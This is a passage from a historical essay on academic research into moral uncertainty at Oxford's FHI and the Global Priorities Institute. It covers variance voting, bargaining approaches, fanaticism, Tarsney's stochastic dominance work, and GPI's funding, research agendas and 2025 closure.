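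Cotton-Barratt supplied two proofs that equalising variance gives each theory an equal say. The first treats a theory that scores all options the same as having no influence, and measures any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. In the example, theory 1's scores lie about 14 units from the nearest uniform set, (10, 10, 10), and theory 2's lie about 707 units from (500, 500, 500). This distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising one equalises the other. The second proof defines equal say as equal voting power, meaning that a tiny increase in a person's credence in any theory should improve the expected outcome, by that theory's standards, by the same amount.

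The thesis and the book differ on which options to include when calculating the variance. In 2014 MacAskill favoured all possible options in all possible decisions. In the book, he and his co-authors tentatively prefer only the options at hand, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. This narrower version also selects future B for every N, because it rescales the theories for each decision, whereas the broader version uses one fixed exchange rate for all decisions.

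Like Lockhart's rule, the narrower version has the drawback that the exchange rate between theories changes from one decision to the next. MacAskill and colleagues answer that they don't intend the rescaled scores to describe real stakes, because these theories have no common stakes.

Removing a losing option can also change the winner under both variance voting and the Borda count. In one of the book's cases, a manager is choosing between three job candidates. He has 30 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda count picks C, but if A withdraws, it picks B by 60 per cent to 40. The authors accept this with some hesitation.

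Most people will have some credence in theories of all three kinds. MacAskill's BPhil thesis combined them in stages, starting with those on a common scale, but Cotton-Barratt pointed out a problem. Suppose someone has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, with A first, B second and C third. She has 2/9 in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in another on the same scale that scores them 0, 10 and 20. The two theories that give scores merge into a block that favours C and holds 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If she then loses all confidence in the theory that scored A highest, the block shrinks to 3/7 and A wins, even though she has rejected a theory that favoured it. The book tentatively recommends combining all the theories in a single step instead, by converting rankings into Borda scores, equalising the variances and taking one expectation over everything.

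### Who contributed what

*Moral Uncertainty* lists the earlier work behind most of its chapters.

| Part of the book | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Chapter 1, replies to objections | Two papers by Bykvist |
| Chapter 2, expected choiceworthiness | A paper by MacAskill and Ord |
| Chapter 3, Borda count | A paper by MacAskill |
| Chapter 4, variance voting | A paper by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord |
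| Chapter 6, fanaticism and incomparability | In part, a paper by MacAskill |
| Chapter 7, metaethics | Two papers by Bykvist and Jonas Olson |

Chapters 2 to 6, chapters 8 and 9, and the opening of chapter 1 also draw on MacAskill's thesis. According to the acknowledgements, many passages in the thesis cited unpublished work by Ord, so Ord contributed more than a list of publications shows. Cotton-Barratt did too, since MacAskill and colleagues say they had very little input on the proofs in chapter 4.

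Bykvist's work with Olson concerns non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval instead of beliefs. A person can be fairly sure that an act is gravely wrong, or certain that it is slightly wrong. Beliefs can represent both confidence and degree of wrongness, because how wrong the act is forms part of what the person believes, and confidence is separate from that. It is harder to see how the strength of an attitude could represent both. The book concludes that moral uncertainty is a significant problem for non-cognitivists.

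FHI announced the book and listed Ord as a senior research fellow. By then MacAskill was at GPI and Bykvist was in Stockholm.

### Following the most probable theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in a 2014 article. The simple version of this rule gives odd results when two theories are equally likely. A man evenly split between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, each time doing what one of his theories permits. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore forbid switching to the theory a person has most recently violated. If the favourite theory permits every option, the person follows the next most likely theory.

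They also needed to address a problem Ord had pointed out to MacAskill, that a theory can lose first place when it is divided into versions. They proposed counting two theories as one if a person is certain she will never face a case in which the theories conflict.

MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she spreads that 98 per cent evenly over 98 versions of the view. All of them recommend the same option today, but they count as separate theories because they would disagree in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and if she follows it, she rejects the option that 98 per cent of her credence supports.

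Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories that share a scale and following the most likely group. The authors answer that this doesn't help Tracy if her versions of prioritarianism have no common scale. Such a case is less far-fetched than it sounds, since in the book they doubt that even prioritarianism and utilitarianism share one.

Choosing the option most likely to be permissible would be right in Tracy's case, but this rule takes no account of the stakes. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident that she should seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, and that not doing so would be a minor wrong. She is 49 per cent confident that inflicting this harm would be a grave wrong. She should go ahead according to both this rule and My Favourite Theory.

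In his thesis, MacAskill also argued that a person who always chooses the option most likely to be permissible can be led through a series of trades that leaves her with something worse, according to every theory, than what she started with. The book leaves this argument out of its case against the rule. The book's own methods can also produce cyclic preferences, and MacAskill and colleagues call such arguments doubtful when defending those methods.

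### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the whole project because they think that uncertainty about facts can affect what a person ought to do, but uncertainty about morality cannot. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that many or even most philosophers agree with them, and called their position "silly". He argued against it only briefly in his thesis. The book replies at length, partly using Bykvist's earlier papers.

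Weatherson argues that hedging between moral theories is a kind of fetishism, because a good person cares about suffering and broken promises, not about rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both, because discovering that an act is wrong should change what she cares about. They also note that Weatherson concedes that someone may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or a form of free riding. If so, a person unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice has a reason to avoid it. This is their best reply, because it means Weatherson already accepts that moral doubt should sometimes guide action.

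Weatherson also raises a regress problem, since a person can be unsure how to deal with moral uncertainty, and unsure how to deal with that uncertainty too. The authors suggest that she go up to the first level where she has no doubts and follow the rule she accepts there. They doubt that any human could be uncertain at every level. But they admit that their sketch doesn't allow anyone to act on a rule without being fully certain of it. This is a serious gap, since few people will be certain that they should maximise expected choiceworthiness.

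Harman argues that moral ignorance, unlike ignorance of facts, is no excuse. In her view, someone who believes that a wrong act is required cares too little about whatever makes it wrong. The book agrees that sincere conviction would not excuse Hitler, but holds that Susan, the doctor with the vial, is blameless because she has considered all the evidence she can find and splits the drug to avoid a grave wrong. Even if Harman is right about blame, people who are unsure still need some way to decide.

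In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski reports Hedden's objection that nobody has found a consistent and non-arbitrary way to compare degrees of wrongness between theories. Hedden knew the Oxford work well, having read parts of Riedener's thesis in draft. The book's main answer is to use the Borda count and variance voting, neither of which needs such comparisons. Some arbitrariness remains, because someone still has to decide the sizes of the options.

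Podgorski defends the project with a new case. An angel who is always honest and knows what is truly good gives Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will do good. The box holds one of two creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. Heloise thinks two theories of value are equally likely. On theory A, which is in fact true, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, the values are reversed.

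Heloise should obviously open the box. But she thinks each creature equally likely, so on theory A the expected value of opening it is (1 − 2)/2, or −0.5. She would leave it shut under a rule that covers only her uncertainty about facts, or under one that calculates this figure for each theory separately and then averages the two. Neither rule accounts for the fact that the box must hold an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is true. Averaging over combinations of theory and creature gives the right value, 1. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour a joint calculation of this kind for a different reason, to stop growing confidence in a view from counting against the option it recommends.

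## The Global Priorities Institute and the growth of the field

MacAskill wrote GPI's first research agenda with Hilary Greaves, the institute's founding director. GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) complained that few academics outside moral philosophy knew of the movement, and that many who did were hostile. They wanted GPI to develop its ideas to academic standards and "to gain widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia".

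In *New releases*, Hutchinson (2017) announced the agenda on 14 December 2017 and advertised research posts. GPI formally became an Oxford institute the next month. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) dropped the talk of winning acceptance from the next version, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, and gave the mission as conducting and promoting foundational research on how to do good. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024), its philosophers said they did not collectively advocate any particular view.

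### GPI's funders

Open Philanthropy, which also funded FHI, was an early supporter of the institute. In February 2018 it recommended a grant of £2,410,953 over five years, according to its grant page, *Global Priorities Institute*. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Global Priorities Institute*, gives a rounder figure of £2 million and adds that two private philanthropists committed another £2 million. In the institute's annual report for 2018–19, Greaves put the total so far at £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors.

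Open Philanthropy continued to fund the institute. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* lists a grant of $3.3 million in April 2020 for hiring early-career research fellows. Good Ventures also lists £2.4 million in 2021 and £2.1 million for operating costs in February 2023. Open Philanthropy lists £2 million in August 2022 and two grants after February 2023 that total £2.4 million. The grants add up to about $17.6 million.

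All of this money was for general support, new fellows or running costs. None of it was specifically for moral uncertainty, unlike Bostrom's European grant. GPI supported research on the subject by employing people who chose to work on it.

### Moral uncertainty in four agendas

In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill gave moral uncertainty its own heading among the "cross-cutting considerations", which matter whatever cause a person supports. Effective altruists usually compared causes by a utilitarian standard, but Greaves and MacAskill thought that even people attracted to this standard would be overconfident if they felt certain of it.

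| Agenda | Place of moral uncertainty | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Own heading among cross-cutting considerations | "How likely is it that we've missed out on the most important cause?" |
| February 2019 | "Moral uncertainty for longtermists", in the chapter on longtermism | "Are there convergent instrumental goals that many different axiologies would agree on?" |
| October 2020 | Same heading, same chapter | How should people discount the future if they are unsure which discount rate is right? |
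| November 2024 | Own heading among general moral issues | "Could we be unaware of the correct moral theory?" |

GPI first defined longtermism as the view that some present actions are better than others mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. Greaves and colleagues thought moral uncertainty might matter especially to longtermists, who may often have to choose between projects that look about equally good in the short run, on every plausible theory of which outcomes are better, but very different in the long run. They moved the general question of how to act under moral uncertainty to an appendix on existing literature. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) kept this arrangement in version 2.1 of *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*.

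The research agenda changed less than its new headings suggest. Most of the nine questions in the 2017 version were already about which causes to support rather than which decision rule to follow. The 2019 version cut them to four and tied them to the long-term future. All three early versions included the question of fanaticism, and GPI's staff kept writing about the general theory while it was in an appendix.

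An example shows why longtermists care about the question that Greaves and colleagues added in 2020. Suppose a policy will produce 1,000 units of benefit in 200 years. Someone who discounts future benefits at 1 per cent a year values it at 137 units today, and someone who discounts at 5 per cent values it at 0.06. A person who thinks the two rates are equally likely to be right, and averages the two values, gets 68. A single rate of about 1.35 per cent would give the same value, so the lower rate almost entirely determines her estimate, although she thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being right.

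### Uncertainty about population ethics

Greaves and Ord found a more extreme version of this effect in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), which predates GPI's formal opening. They examined theories of how the number of people and their welfare together determine how good an outcome is. They showed that, as the number of lives at stake grows, a person who maximises expected value will increasingly side with the total view, or with views on which a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some critical level, even with little credence in those views.

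For example, suppose there are 10 billion people with a welfare level of 80, and someone can add n billion more at a level of 60. This is a gain of 60n billion on the total view but a loss on the average view, since average welfare falls by 20n/(10 + n).

The total and average views can be compared if helping one existing person has the same value on both. A point of average welfare is then worth 10 billion points of total welfare, and the loss on the average view is 200n/(10 + n) billion points, which stays below 200 billion however large n gets. The next table gives the results for someone with 1 per cent credence in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view.

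| People added (billions) | Gain on the total view × 0.01 | Loss on the average view × 0.99 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | −93 |
| 100 | 60 | 180 | −120 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 196 | +404 |

The verdict switches at 320 billion extra people. With a credence of one in ten thousand in the total view, it would switch at about 33 trillion. Longtermists can welcome this, because people who doubt the total view would still have strong reason to protect a very large future. But it also looks a lot like fanaticism, since a theory the person thinks is almost certainly false determines her decision.

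In *Introducing GPI's new research agenda*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the argument doesn't fit the most plausible ways of putting axiologies on one scale, such as variance normalisation. In this example, the objection is correct for the version of variance voting that the 2020 book prefers. With only two options, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on both views, so the average view wins by 99 to 1 however many people are at stake. If the exchange rate stays fixed across all decisions, as in MacAskill's thesis, the total view still wins once the population is large enough.

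The result depends on whether the two views share a measure, such as the value of helping an existing person. Someone who replied to the reader particularly encouraged responses in academic publications, because GPI wanted to bring such topics into the academic mainstream.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves also worked on a method designed partly to address fanaticism. She wrote *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* with Cotton-Barratt, who was at FHI according to the web page *GPI's research agenda*. The paper replaces Bostrom's parliament with economists' models of bargaining. It was released by GPI as a working paper in 2019 and published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2023.

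The mathematician John Nash developed the best-known of these models. For each option, it multiplies together the parties' gains compared with having no agreement. The parties should settle on the option with the largest product. A weighted version gives theories unequal bargaining power by raising each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory.

Suppose a person has 0.7 credence in theory 1 and 0.3 in theory 2, and must divide a budget between two causes. Each theory values only its own cause, and without an agreement she spends nothing. If x is the share that goes to theory 1's cause, she should choose x to maximise

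x^0.7 × (1 − x)^0.3

The logarithm of this expression is 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1 − x). It peaks where 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7, so each cause gets a share equal to the person's credence in its theory.

Multiplying theory 2's stakes by 1,000 makes the product about 7.9 times larger for every value of x, so the best division is still 70 to 30. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would give everything to theory 1's cause under the original stakes, because 0.7 is more than 0.3, but everything to theory 2's cause under the larger stakes, because 300 is more than 0.7. Splitting a theory into versions that agree about the budget doesn't change the bargain either, since x^0.35 × x^0.35 = x^0.7.

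In their abstract, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say only that bargaining seems "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism. The caution is justified, because the method has several problems:

- The answer depends on what happens if the theories fail to agree. If theory 1's cause would get a fifth of the budget anyway, its share of the bargain rises from 70 to 76 per cent. Real negotiators usually know what they will be left with if talks fail. Moral theories don't negotiate, so somebody has to make up a fallback for them.
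- A theory that gains nothing from an option makes the whole product zero. It can therefore veto that option, however little credence the person has in it, as long as some other option would give every theory a gain.
- The method ignores stakes even when they are comparable. Take the deathbed case that a LessWrong reader raised against the parliament, and suppose the person has 51 per cent credence that A is slightly better than B and 49 per cent that it is vastly worse. If she can use a lottery, and each theory's fallback is the option it ranks lower, the bargain gives A a 51 per cent chance. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would simply choose B.

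Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was still the better approach overall.

### Tarsney's work at GPI

Tarsney joined GPI after finishing the Maryland thesis and was on the team by late 2018. A GPI update from that time listed four of Tarsney's papers in progress, three of which bear on moral uncertainty.

Weatherson concluded from his regress problem that some norms, including moral norms, bind people whatever they believe. Tarsney accepted the general point but applied it to just one norm, the enkratic principle, which roughly requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do. A person could then act on this principle without first being certain that it is correct, which the 2020 book's sketch doesn't allow. Sceptics may still ask why this principle alone should be exempt from doubt.

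Philip Trammell, also at GPI, tried to show that the regress is harmless under some conditions. Suppose one theory values an act at 0 and another at 12, and a person is unsure whether to settle a third or two thirds of the way from 0 to 12, which gives 4 or 8. If she has the same doubt about those two figures, she gets 5.33 or 6.67, and with each further round the values get closer to 6. Trammell proved that under certain assumptions a person's endless hierarchy of doubts converges like this on a definite value for each act.

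In another paper, Tarsney asked how to combine theories that score options with theories that only rank them. One solution is to strip every theory down to the structure they all share. Another is to add structure to the theories that only rank, as the 2020 book does when it turns rankings into Borda scores. Tarsney tentatively preferred a third, which combines the theories of each kind first and then combines the results, but he called it the "least bad". Cotton-Barratt's example, in which A wins after a person rejects a theory that favoured A, counts against this third solution.

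In his third paper, Tarsney used stochastic dominance to propose a way of resisting fanaticism that keeps most of what makes expected value attractive. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Tarsney suggested that people need only avoid dominated options.

This sounds too weak to be useful, since even a 50% chance of gaining 3 units doesn't dominate a certain gain of 1, because it may yield nothing. People are also very unsure how much value there is in the rest of the world, and including that uncertainty changes the comparison. In the table, this background value follows a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with exponential tails, centred on 0 with a scale of 10.

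| Chance that total value is at least | Certain gain of 1 | Even chance of 3 | One-in-a-million chance of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 83.4% | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 20.3% | 21.6% | 18.4% |

The even chance of 3 now does better than the certain gain at every level, so a person should prefer it. The long shot has by far the highest expected value, 10 units, but gives a worse chance than the certain gain of reaching any of the levels shown. It doesn't dominate the certain gain, so she may turn it down.

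How much protection this offers depends on how uncertain the background is. If the scale were 10 million instead of 10, the long shot would dominate too. Tarsney thought the required uncertainty is appropriate for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. Such a person would have to accept many risky bets, though generally not the most extreme ones.

### The growth of the field

MacAskill and colleagues reported one book and fewer than twenty articles in 2020, and there seems to be no later count. Other signs suggest that the field was growing from a very small base. Earlier discussions of the subject's practical implications were few enough for MacAskill (2019) to list in a footnote to *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*. He believed that his points about equality, egoism and population ethics, among other topics, were new.

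GPI's 2019 agenda lists twelve items of background reading on moral uncertainty. Eight came from outside the Oxford group, all dating from 2000 to 2015. The three most recent, including the forthcoming book, came from Oxford. This pattern fits a subject that started elsewhere and became more concentrated in Oxford, though Greaves and colleagues naturally knew their own group's unpublished work best. Doctoral theses were more evenly spread. MacAskill and Riedener wrote theirs at Oxford, Sepielli at Rutgers and Tarsney at Maryland.

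After 2020, research on moral uncertainty reached a wider readership. In 2024, Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and MacAskill wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, and Jacob Barrett of GPI and Andreas Schmidt brought it into political philosophy with a paper on moral uncertainty and public justification. Work also came from outside GPI, such as C. Baker's *Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism* (2024) in *Philosophical Studies*.

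Moral uncertainty remained a minor interest at GPI. Its final list of publications has 27 works under decision theory and ethics, and only about five are mainly about uncertainty between moral theories or theories of rational choice. At least six are about fanaticism or tiny probabilities of enormous value. One of these, by Nick Beckstead and Thomas, concerns the same choice between recklessness and timidity that Newberry and Ord had taken from Beckstead's thesis. Much of this research deals with uncertainty about facts, so a problem that Ross had raised about moral theories became part of a larger debate.

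GPI also tried to interest outsiders in its research. In 2019 it hosted 14 early-career researchers for up to about eight weeks each, along with ten more-senior visitors, and over its lifetime it held 20 academic workshops. These programmes covered all of GPI's interests, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people took up moral uncertainty.

### GPI's closure

In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt described taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. By November 2024, GPI's philosophy agenda had chapters on the mind and on artificial intelligence, and it again included moral uncertainty among the general issues, with five groups of questions. One was whether people ought, in any important sense, to act differently because of their moral uncertainty, which Weatherson, Harman and Hedden had disputed years before.

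GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. Its closing notice does not give a reason or name a successor. The institute expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue many parts of its work and invited readers to sign up for news of any future project.

Some of that work was still coming out as GPI closed. Tarsney's *Expected Value, To a Point*, on moral decisions under background uncertainty, appeared in *Noûs* in 2025. Now that FHI and GPI have closed, research on moral uncertainty seems to depend mostly on individual philosophers at different universities, as it did before 2009.
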